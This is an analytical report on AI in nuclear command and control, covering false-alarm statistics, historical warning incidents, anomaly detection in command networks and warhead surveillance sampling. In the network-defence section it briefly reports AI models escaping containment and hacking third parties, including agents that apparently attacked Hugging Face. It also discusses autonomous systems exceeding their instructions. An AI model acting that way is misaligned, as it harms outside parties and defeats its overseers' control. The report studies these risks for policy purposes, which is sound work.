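Two American senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated this balance after a run of false alerts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections, and called the balance "a continuing problem".

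### Trading false alarms for misses

Suppose software gives each day a score for how much it looks like an attack. Ordinary days cluster around a low score and attack days around a high one, forming two bell curves. Their tails overlap, so no threshold can separate them perfectly. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column assumes a 1% chance of attack each year.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Chance that an alert means an attack |
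|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | One every 4 years | 1 in 6,000 | 4% |
| Middle | One every 27 years | 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| Higher | One every 220 years | 1 in 200 | 69% |

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, engineers have to separate the curves further with better sensors, features or models. AI would have to do this to cut false alarms without raising misses. A drop in alerts is not enough to show that it has, because a higher threshold would produce the same drop.

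False alarms can also lead to misses if the people who receive them start to ignore alerts. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real alert. At the lower threshold in the table, an officer who assumed that every alert was false would be right 96% of the time.

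### What one alert is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alert if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alert if there isn't. The prior is the odds of an attack before the alert, and it depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen.

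In the middle row of the table, a 1% chance of attack a year is about 2.7 in 100,000 a day. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 days, so the likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.0001, or 9,990. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.27 that an alarm signals a real attack, which is a probability of 0.27 / 1.27, or 21%.

Over 10,000 years at these rates, there would be 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and 365 false alarms. Nearly four out of five of the system's roughly 465 alerts would be false, even though it rarely makes mistakes, because attacks are rarer still.

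The mathematical case for dual phenomenology is that a second sensor's agreement can greatly raise the probability that an alarm is real. If the second sensor also detects 99.9% of attacks, wrongly agrees with a false alarm 1% of the time, and makes errors independently of the first, its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100, from 0.27 to 27. The probability of an attack is then about 96%.

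But suppose that 10% of false alarms have a cause that fools both sensors. The second sensor then wrongly agrees in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

The second sensor's agreement now multiplies the odds of an attack by only about nine, which brings the probability to about 71%. With a better second sensor, one that wrongly agreed only 0.1% of the time when nothing fooled both, the probability would rise to just 73%. The money would be better spent finding and removing the causes that fool both sensors, which is why common-mode failure matters so much in this field.

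Requiring both sensors to report an attack also makes the system more likely to miss one. If each sensor misses one attack in 1,000, the system misses about one in 500. Waiting for both also delays the warning. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did.

### The prior that nobody can measure

All of these results depend on the assumed 1% a year. The next table changes only that assumption.

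| Assumed chance of attack | One alert | Two independent sensors agree | They agree, but 10% of false alarms fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.3% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.1% a year | 3% | 73% | 20% |
| 1% a year | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| 10% a year | 73% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1% on this particular day | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

We can't tell from history which row is right. There has been no nuclear missile attack in the 69 years since the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental missile in 1957. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, the probability of going that long without one would be about 50%. If it were 0.1%, the probability would be 93%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of less than two, even though the two figures imply very different probabilities that an alert is real. The absence of attacks becomes surprising only at around 4% a year, where its probability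 is about 6%.

There is also no reason to think that the chance of an attack has stayed the same. It was presumably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis than on an ordinary day in the 1990s, and no one has a set of similar crises from which to calculate a rate. Experts can offer estimates, but these are judgements about the intentions of foreign leaders, a weakness shared by the KGB's VRYAN program.

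The bottom row is the most worrying. In a severe crisis, an officer might reasonably put the chance of an attack that day at 1%. A single alert would then imply a 99% chance of attack, though the sensor would be no more accurate than the week before. It might even be less accurate, because crises bring exercises, unusual flights and hurried changes to equipment. If fear led the officer to set the initial estimate too high, the probability calculated with Bayes' rule would be too high as well.

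An AI model that outputs a "probability of attack" has a built-in prior, even if its designers didn't choose one. A classifier trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days would start from even odds unless someone corrected it. With the sensor in the example, it would output a 99.99% probability of attack after one alert. A likelihood ratio is a safer output because it measures the strength of the evidence and leaves the prior for people to debate.

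### Different thresholds for different actions

The right threshold also depends on what happens after the alert. In standard decision theory, one should act when

odds of attack > harm from acting on a false alarm / harm from failing to act on a real attack

Sending bomber crews to start their engines does little harm if the alarm is false. If failing to do so in a real attack would be 1,000 times worse, starting them makes sense when the odds of a real attack exceed 0.001, and the odds after the single alert in the example are well above that. Launching missiles is different because no one can recall them. A mistaken launch might be 100 times worse than failing to launch before a real attack arrived, perhaps because submarines would survive to retaliate. In that case the odds would have to exceed 100, and alerts from two independent sensors raise them only to 27. These harm ratios are illustrative,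 and no test can supply them or the prior.

The staged American warning conferences follow roughly this pattern. Duty officers hold the first, a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, more senior people join a threat assessment conference and begin measures to help forces survive. The President joins at the next stage, a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater published counts of these conferences covering 18 months.

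| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There had never been a missile attack conference by the time they wrote. Comparable counts for later years do not appear to be public.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, lists five threat assessment conferences instead of four. The extra one, on 6 June 1980, is probably a mistake. In *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, staff wrote that officers had contained the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, and Brown's memo to Carter mentions only a missile display conference.

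The routine conferences all began with something physical that the sensors had detected, or with a change to the sensors themselves. The worst American alarms came from a separate source of error, which Hart and Goldwater found in computers and communications equipment. NORAD officials thought this equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but they were relying on memory because NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

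Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), after a call about the warning, William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained. NORAD kept a catalogue of objects in orbit, with predictions of when they would fall, so a program that compared the radar track with the catalogue might have caught the error without machine learning.

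In the other case, on 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine force launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor could only have confirmed that the missile existed. The worked example assumes that one false alarm in ten has a cause of this type, which produces a false alarm on both sensors. If the share were one in four, agreement between the sensors would imply only a 52% chance of attack. Four conferences are far too few to establish such a rate, but they give reason to doubt that 10% is pessimistic.

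### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack. The software was being used to test NORAD's computers and had somehow transferred its data to the live warning display. This corrects press reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

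Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on their highest alert and that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. In a later collection of records, the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD had concluded that an "attack was underway". The timing in these accounts is hard to reconcile, but the main safeguard was still that officers could compare the display with what the sensors were detecting.

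The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, recounted that Odom woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and called again just before Brzezinski was due to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits June, when the first false display appeared at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates's explanation that an exercise tape caused the alarm fits November.

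A learned detector would probably have repeated this error. Engineers have no real attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulations, and the false data came from a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack. A good classifier might have given it a very high attack score. Software monitoring the raw sensor feeds would have found nothing unusual, but that would have helped only if operators had seen the result next to the main display. The simplest reliable check is a fixed rule that every missile on the screen must trace back to a recorded sensor reading.

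NORAD dealt with the cause by moving software tests to a separate site, which GAO says cost $16 million. The move greatly reduced the chance of test data reaching a live screen, and it did not make the warning system less sensitive to real missiles.

### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

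The first sign came on 28 May, when a SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after SAC's first false display that day, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already hit their targets.

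Officers soon suspected an error because the sensors had detected nothing, different command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its staff could say all was clear but couldn't see what they were sending to everyone else.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Convening it automatically triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Software that triggers actions from alerts could have the same problem unless its designers also specify how an all-clear cancels those actions.

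After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to recognise the error if it happened again. NORAD also ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings returned. Although engineers had seen the error three days earlier, the program did not identify it immediately, and SAC crews started their engines again. This is probably the closest thing in the public record to a trial of software for catching false nuclear alarms.

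Whether a learned detector would have done better depends on where it was placed. One that classified satellite and radar data would have missed the error, because the fault occurred after the analysis, in the equipment that prepared messages. An unsupervised detector monitoring the outgoing messages could have flagged a report of 2,020 missiles as extraordinary, but it could have flagged a real attack of that size for the same reason. To tell a false report from a real one, it would have needed to compare the messages with the sensor data or with what other command posts had received. A model at SAC that used only NORAD's messages might have repeated the false alarm.

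Engineers reduced NORAD's false alarms without using machine learning or requiring stronger evidence of an attack. They added error-checking codes, traced each message from input to output, and gave the line checks a format that no one could mistake for an attack warning. They also gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting.

Another change affected SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the data that SAC received directly from the sensors. This would have prevented the engine starts in June, but in a real attack it could have used up some of the few minutes the crews had to escape.

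Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials were too ready to blame a chip or a tape for design failures. He pointed out that the same alarms could have turned out worse during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The prior probability of an attack would have been higher, and during missile tests sensors would also have been detecting real launches.

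### September 1983: sunlight and five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that the system misclassified sunlight reflected from high cloud as the heat of rocket engines.

Petrov's job was to assess and report the warning, while others decided whether to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it describes a doubting officer as all that stopped a Soviet launch. But his report still mattered a great deal, because a confirmed warning would have reached a leadership that already feared a surprise attack.

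Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Bayes' rule supports this reasoning if most attacks would be large. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50. In the earlier example, a 21% chance of attack would fall to about 0.5%. Assuming that attacks would be large could also cause a real one to be missed, because a country might first fire a few missiles at leaders or command posts.

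A supervised classifier could have caught this error if its training data had included similar reflections that people had correctly labelled. Such examples seem unlikely to have been available because the Soviet system had been in service for only about a year. A classifier trained mainly on rocket plumes and ordinary ground fires might have accepted the sunlight as a launch all five times. Other new sensors have also produced errors their designers did not expect. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting echoes from the moon.

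Software might have helped more by using the positions of the satellite and the sun to lower confidence whenever a reflection was possible. Engineers could write that as a fixed rule, but only after they had recognised the problem. The rule would also make the system less sensitive at times an attacker might be able to predict.

### January 1995: a real rocket, but not a missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly the first shot in a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

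Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The sensors had worked properly, so a second kind of sensor would not have prevented the alarm. A satellite with a view of the launch site would have detected a real rocket engine and confirmed the radar detection.

A learned detector could easily have made the same error. The rocket was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, so a model trained on past launches would have had few good matches for it and might have picked a submarine missile as the closest. Hruby and Miller call this "brittle failure". The missing information was in a letter, and an ordinary database of announced launches, linked to the radar display, would probably have been enough, as long as operators treated a match as evidence rather than proof. Otherwise an attacker could announce a research launch and fire a missile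 instead.

### Would AI cut false alarms without adding misses?

The argument that AI will reduce false alarms is plausible but has little direct evidence to support it. In his master's thesis, *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, the US Navy officer Falcone (2019) suggests using deep learning to identify false positives in sensor data. He compares this with radiology, where models learn from scans that experts have already diagnosed and so miss fewer cancers. The comparison works for single missiles, since the American warning centre was already receiving data on up to 600 real launches a year when Canan described it in 1989. It does not work for attacks, because there are almost no real examples to learn from.

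*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a related argument that effective systems could give earlier and more accurate warning, leaving leaders more time to consider a response. It cites *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which makes that case but also warns that automation is often brittle and lacks people's ability to take in the wider context. The extra time could reduce mistaken responses even if the software were no more accurate than the people it helped. If it completed the first assessment two minutes sooner and leaders used those minutes to wait for radar, they could gain a second, partly independent piece of evidence.

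The best available numbers are still those for Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software, which is in development. If the 80% cut in false tracks that Sodders reported carried over to the false alarms in the worked example, the chance that a single alert meant an attack would rise from 21% to 58%. But there are two problems with assuming that the cut would carry over.

The first concerns misses. Software with a true miss rate of 3.5% would still catch all of the study's 83 or so real events about one time in 20. That miss rate is 35 times the one in the worked example, but the chance that an alert was real would still be 57%, almost the same as before. An evaluator who looked only at the share of alerts that turned out to be real would not notice the difference.

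It is also unclear how many serious false alarms involve bad tracks. Better track classification might have prevented the October 1979 alarm and, with the right training data, the one in September 1983. It would not have prevented the alarm caused by the faulty chip, and the Norwegian rocket was a real track. The November 1979 data came from a simulated attack, which is what a classifier would be built to detect.

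So AI could plausibly reduce false tracks without adding many misses, and engineers can check this for familiar missiles by running the software on recorded launches. There is no comparable support for the broader claim that AI would reduce false warnings of nuclear attack without making the system more likely to miss a real one. Engineers would have to estimate that miss rate from simulated attacks, and the estimate would depend on how well the people who wrote the simulations had guessed what a real attack would look like.

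Ordinary engineering also has limits. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its earlier false reports, but that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at other command posts, so the same sensor readings could produce different warnings.

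## Detecting intrusions and faults in nuclear communications networks

Faults like the one that caused the false missile warnings of June 1980 arise in communications equipment, so monitoring the networks is a separate job from monitoring the sensors. Software checks the networks for signs of failing equipment, corrupted data or intrusion, and it may also help keep warnings and orders flowing until people fix the problem.

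Anomaly detection in a nuclear communications network can draw on message traffic (which stations exchange messages, how often and in what format), log-ins, software behaviour on each machine, and equipment readings such as temperature and error rates. One odd reading is rarely enough to identify the cause. If a relay station starts repeating messages, it might have a failing part, a new software version or an intruder. Combining the data can narrow this down. A fault is more likely if the errors rise with the cabinet's temperature, and an intrusion is more likely if they began just after an unscheduled log-in.

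### Building a baseline

A security company that protects thousands of businesses can train its software on attacks against all of them. Isolation keeps many intruders out of a nuclear network, but it also means that engineers have few recorded attacks to learn from and can't send their traffic to an outside company for analysis. The practical choice is therefore an unsupervised detector. Engineers record the network in normal operation for months, including during exercises, and train a model to predict each reading from the ones before it. In use, the software measures the gap between the two:

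r = |observed − predicted|

It raises an alert when r stays above a limit. Isolation makes the predictions more accurate, because machines that exchange the same few messages all day behave more regularly than office workers. For the most regular traffic, such as NORAD's constant line checks, a fixed rule would probably work just as well.

If an intruder was already in the network when the baseline was recorded, the model will treat the intruder's activity as normal, so engineers need to check the machines against trusted copies of their software before they start recording. Peacetime recordings also contain little that resembles a crisis, when extra staff log in at odd hours and units move to backup sites.

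Old equipment makes detection harder. Nuclear command systems used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop thought much of the American system was not modern enough to support AI in operations. Some older machines may not keep the records a detector needs, so it would have only network traffic to analyse.

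Replacing the equipment solves that problem but changes what counts as normal. Suppose an old terminal sends a status report every 60 seconds and its replacement sends one every five seconds. Status traffic rises twelvefold, and a detector trained on the old terminal flags every new terminal. Operators could silence it by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more faults and intrusions. They would do better to keep a separate baseline for each type of equipment, give the detector a list of planned changes, and run it on the new terminals for a while before relying on it. Even so, faults and intrusions would be harder to spot during the changeover. The workshop participants described American modernisation as still at a relatively early stage, so normal traffic would keep changing for years.

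### A civilian test at Purdue's reactor

A civilian experiment gives some idea of how well this approach can work. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) used data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls, to test whether software could recognise false readings that showed the reactor shutting down while it was still running at high power.

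The team collected 265,000 seconds of data, about 74 hours, between August 2022 and June 2023. The model used eight signals, including the neutron count, which tracks the reactor's power, and the positions of the control rods. From the last 30 seconds of readings, it predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead. The team trained it only on data from normal operation. Training took 47 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent the use of such a model elsewhere.

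They then tested it on genuine start-ups and power changes, 11 genuine emergency shutdowns, and three sets of falsified data lasting 26 minutes each. At first they flagged any reading whose prediction error passed a fixed limit. Depending on the limit, this classified 66% to 77% of the readings in the falsified sets correctly. That is a poor result, because the published figures imply that about two thirds of those readings were genuine, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 66%. When they averaged the error over the last five seconds and the last 60 seconds, accuracy on the falsified sets rose to 93%, and the software wrongly flagged less than 1% of the readings from genuine operation.

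These figures all count one-second readings rather than incidents, so the detection rate looks worse than it was and the false-alarm rate looks better. The software flagged only about 80% of the falsified readings, but most of those it missed came at the start, before the false shutdown began. Once the false power reading started to fall, it caught the falsification every time. Wrongly flagging 0.8% of normal readings would mean about 700 flagged seconds in a continuous day of operation. Many would be consecutive, so operators would see fewer separate alarms, but Dahm and colleagues don't report how many. A nuclear command network would have many links to monitor, and 200 links with the same error rate would produce about 140,000 flagged seconds a day.

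The team also tried to separate falsified data from other anomalies, using rules based on how the reactor works. For example, if the recorded position of a control rod changes while another signal shows that the rod is not moving, one of the two must be wrong. No reading from the genuine emergency shutdowns violated these rules. In one falsified set every flagged reading violated a rule, but in another fewer than a quarter did. Dahm and colleagues treat two violations in a row as proof of falsification rather than broken equipment. But they didn't test any broken sensors, and a jammed position sensor would presumably violate the same rule. They leave drifting sensors to future work.

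The study covers one reactor and one kind of deception, and it assumes that the intruder knows nothing about the detector. There is also a deeper difference between a reactor and a communications network. Dahm and colleagues count an attack as successfully detected when

ε < |Δ| ≤ ε_H

Here Δ is the difference between the false reading and the true one, ε is the smallest difference the software can detect, and ε_H is the smallest that does harm. In a reactor, a slightly wrong reading may do no damage, which leaves a range in which the software can catch the problem early. A message may have no such range. In 1980, changing a few zeros to twos was enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft. Error-checking and authentication codes protect message content better, because engineers design them to catch even a one-character change. A learned detector is more useful for equipment readings and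 traffic patterns, which have no exact right answer to check against.

### Alert, reroute or cut off

What the software may do after it finds something matters more than which model it uses.

| Permission | If the alarm is false | If the intrusion is real |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an operator | The operator loses time checking | The intruder stays until a person acts |
| Reroute traffic | Messages take a slower or busier path | Messages avoid the suspect link, but the intruder can still use it |
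| Cut off a node | A healthy station loses contact | The intruder loses that route into the rest of the network |

An intrusion could spread before anyone had read the alert, which is a reason to let software cut off a node. But cutting off a node could also block a presidential order, which must always get through.

Suppose, for illustration, that a command post can reach a bomber base by satellite, landline and radio, and that each link is down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. All three are down together 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), so one order in 8,000 would fail to arrive. In a crisis, the base calls in extra staff, who log in at unusual hours and send far more messages than the software's baseline contains. The software misclassifies this activity as an intrusion and cuts off the satellite link, which was working normally. With two links left, one order in 400 would fail to arrive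 (0.05²).

The software could also miss a real intruder. If the intruder can block only the satellite link, one order in 400 would fail, the same as in the false alarm, so cutting off the link would have gained nothing. If the intruder goes on to disable a second link, one order in 20 would fail, and cutting off the satellite link in time would have prevented that.

Cutting off a compromised link can lower the chance of failure by 4.75 percentage points, while cutting off a healthy one raises it by about 0.24 points. If every intrusion would spread to a second link, it makes sense to cut off the first when the alarm has more than about a 5% chance of being real. If only one intrusion in ten would spread, that threshold rises to about 33%. Real intrusions into such a network are presumably rare, so, as with attack warnings, most alarms could be false, and even the 5% threshold might be hard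 to reach.

The example counts only whether orders arrive, but an intruder might also corrupt warning data. That risk strengthens the case for cutting the link, because the sealed codes that protect launch orders would not prevent it. But the example also assumes that the software makes one mistake at a time. The crisis would make traffic look abnormal on all three links at once, so the software could cause a common-mode failure by cutting off several. If it cut off two, one order in 20 would fail, as with the spreading intruder, and if it cut off all three, the base would be unreachable. A fixed rule outside the learned model could prevent this by requiring a person's approval before the software cuts off a second link to the same station.

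Operators would notice a wrongly severed link quickly and could restore it, if the manual control doesn't depend on the same software. A missed intrusion might last for months. In peacetime, that favours cutting off a suspect link and spending an hour inspecting it. In a crisis, an hour is longer than the whole warning time of a missile attack. In the earlier example, leaders had 15 minutes of warning but only one minute to decide, so even a slower route that delayed their order by a minute would leave them no time to decide.

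Monitoring software would do more harm by cutting off a warning radar than by cutting one of several links to a base. Officers waiting for the radar to confirm a satellite detection might take the missing data as evidence of a false alarm or of an attack on the radar. Their display would have to show that the software had cut the link.

The safest automatic action is probably to copy traffic onto a second path while keeping the first, since a false alarm would only use up some capacity. Copying would add little for launch orders, which the United States already sends by several routes at once, but it could help with conferences and sensor data. The decision to cut off a node that carries warnings or orders seems better left to a person, at least until tests show how the software behaves when the whole network is busy.

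### American work on network defence

Public statements about American work in this area are mostly assertions. Scharre and Depp mentioned NC3 cybersecurity to War on the Rocks but did not name a programme, explain what the AI does or say whether anything is fielded.

According to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024), General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference that year that nuclear command systems needed both AI and "robust cybersecurity measures", but he did not describe a system that combined them. He said the command had "a long way to go" in centralising its data and that "disparate data formats" were holding it back. A detector that compares readings across a network needs them in compatible formats, so his remarks about data are better evidence of the state of the work than his support for AI.

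The 2025 workshop had 30 participants from government, universities and think tanks. They believed AI was already present in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signal processing. They suggested it could help verify identities and signals in communications, but this remains a proposal. They knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging such proposals. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any AI function with simpler technical upgrades and changes in doctrine before adopting it. For network monitoring, that would mean asking how many of the same problems could be solved by better authentication, new equipment or another independent link.

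### When an intrusion looks like an attack

Better monitoring has become more urgent in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points to the "unprecedented offensive cyber abilities" of the newest AI models and to cases in which models escaped containment and hacked third parties. In one case, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. This does not show that an AI system could get into an isolated nuclear network, but it makes it easier to imagine an intrusion that no government ordered.

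Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University took up that possibility in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If it then interfered with a nuclear command network, the country that owned it might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. She wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks.

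Jiang added that the defence could cause the same confusion. One country's software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This is a strong reason to limit automatic responses to the defender's own network. Even then, a rival that saw nuclear forces switching to backup links might wonder what they were preparing for.

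Other Chinese experts share the concern. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that governments may find it harder to distinguish malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Detection software can help with only part of this, because it may show that something entered the network and what it changed, but not whether a foreign leader approved the intrusion.

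Jiang (2026) notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the nodes of nuclear networks may also be widely distributed and include many civilian or dual-use systems. An intruder looking for conventional military secrets could therefore enter a nuclear network by accident, and the defender would see where the intrusion was but not its purpose.

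The danger of such a misreading depends on how long the defender has to investigate. An intrusion, unlike a missile, has no known time of impact, so leaders may have longer than the minutes described in the Reuters report to decide whether the other government has attacked. Jiang himself lists cyberattack accusations between the United States and China, including Beijing's claim that American intelligence had targeted its national time service since 2022. Those accusations damaged trust but did not lead to war.

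The deadline would come from the defender's fear of losing control of its nuclear forces before it could use them. Experts in China worry that AI-enabled cyber systems threaten the survival of the country's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In September 2026 Washington announced a channel with Beijing for reporting AI incidents (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026), but a call would help only if the defender was willing to wait for an explanation. A government with several independent links to its forces could wait longer than one that expected to lose contact with them at any moment.

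## Predicting warhead ageing and maintenance needs

Engineers who study ageing warheads have far more time than officers in a warning centre, but they have few failures to learn from. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s, and most warheads that engineers open work.

Engineers learn how warheads are ageing mainly from stockpile surveillance, the regular withdrawal of warheads from service so that technicians can inspect them and test their parts without a nuclear explosion. Machine learning could help engineers interpret the results and forecast when parts will wear out, but the small number of failures limits what it can learn.

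### Taking warheads apart

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) takes warheads from the armed services and from production lines, and technicians dismantle them and look for anything abnormal, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). Coggeshall (2021), in the Los Alamos National Laboratory article *Weapons surveillance*, explains that technicians begin with methods that leave the parts usable, such as looking at the outside and scanning the inside. They then test a smaller number of parts to destruction, because some questions can't be answered any other way. Technicians also rebuild some warheads with measuring equipment and substitutes for the nuclear materials, and the Air Force or Navy flies them.

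An anomaly leads to an investigation only if an engineer judges that it could affect safety or reliability. Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, an article from the early 2000s, describes the process at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the non-nuclear parts. The engineer opens a "significant finding investigation" and brings in people who know the weapon. They look for the cause, assess the effect and recommend what to do, and the design group decides whether to make a repair. NNSA writes that these investigations can last through several annual reviews.

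In those reviews, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the head of Strategic Command each assess the stockpile, and their conclusions go to the President. In fiscal year 2024, the directors concluded that the stockpile was safe and effective and that no problem required an explosive test.

NNSA replaces certain parts, such as power sources, at fixed intervals and needs no forecast for them, because engineers understand well how they age. Forecasts matter more for parts that have no replacement date.

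### What 22 warheads can show

When Sandia Lab News described the programme, staff picked 11 warheads at random each year from each of nine types, or 22 of each type over two years. The chance that at least one warhead in the sample has a given defect is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of warheads with the defect and n is the size of the sample. If 10% have the defect, the chance that all 22 sampled warheads are sound is 0.9²², or about 10%, so P is about 90%.

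| Share of warheads with the defect | Chance that a sample of 22 includes one | Sample needed for a 90% chance | Time needed at 11 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 | 2 years |
| 5% | 68% | 45 | 4 years |
| 2% | 36% | 114 | 10 years |
| 1% | 20% | 230 | 21 years |

If engineers inspect 22 warheads of one type and find none with a given defect, they can be 90% confident that the defect affects fewer than 10% of that type, but they can't rule it out. A defect in 1% of warheads would probably go unnoticed for years. Engineers would need to inspect about 230 warheads to be equally confident that a defect affects fewer than 1%, and by then it might have spread or the type might have left service.

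The formula assumes a very large stockpile. Technicians sample warheads without putting them back, so for a small stockpile engineers should use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the shrinking pool. For a type with 1,000 warheads, ten of them defective, they would need to sample 205 instead of 230, which is still about a fifth of the total. Darby reported in *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability* that one of Sandia's techniques gave too small a sample for small stockpiles, although another gave the right size.

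Accounts of the rule also vary. NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* gives 13 tests a year, which would raise the two-year chance to about 94%. In the Sandia presentation *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, Fernandez (2011) allows almost three years to reach 90%. He considers the approach inefficient and quotes a 2009 warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, that surveillance was "becoming inadequate".

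The sample is much smaller for faults that appear only in flight. In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), officials said that three flight tests a year gave a 90% chance of finding a defect present in 18% of warheads, and that two a year gave the same chance of finding one present in 22%. The 18% figure fits the formula if the tests run for four years, for a total of 12. Two a year over the same period is eight tests, which would give a 90% chance only if the defect were present in 25% of warheads, so the 22% figure looks slightly optimistic.

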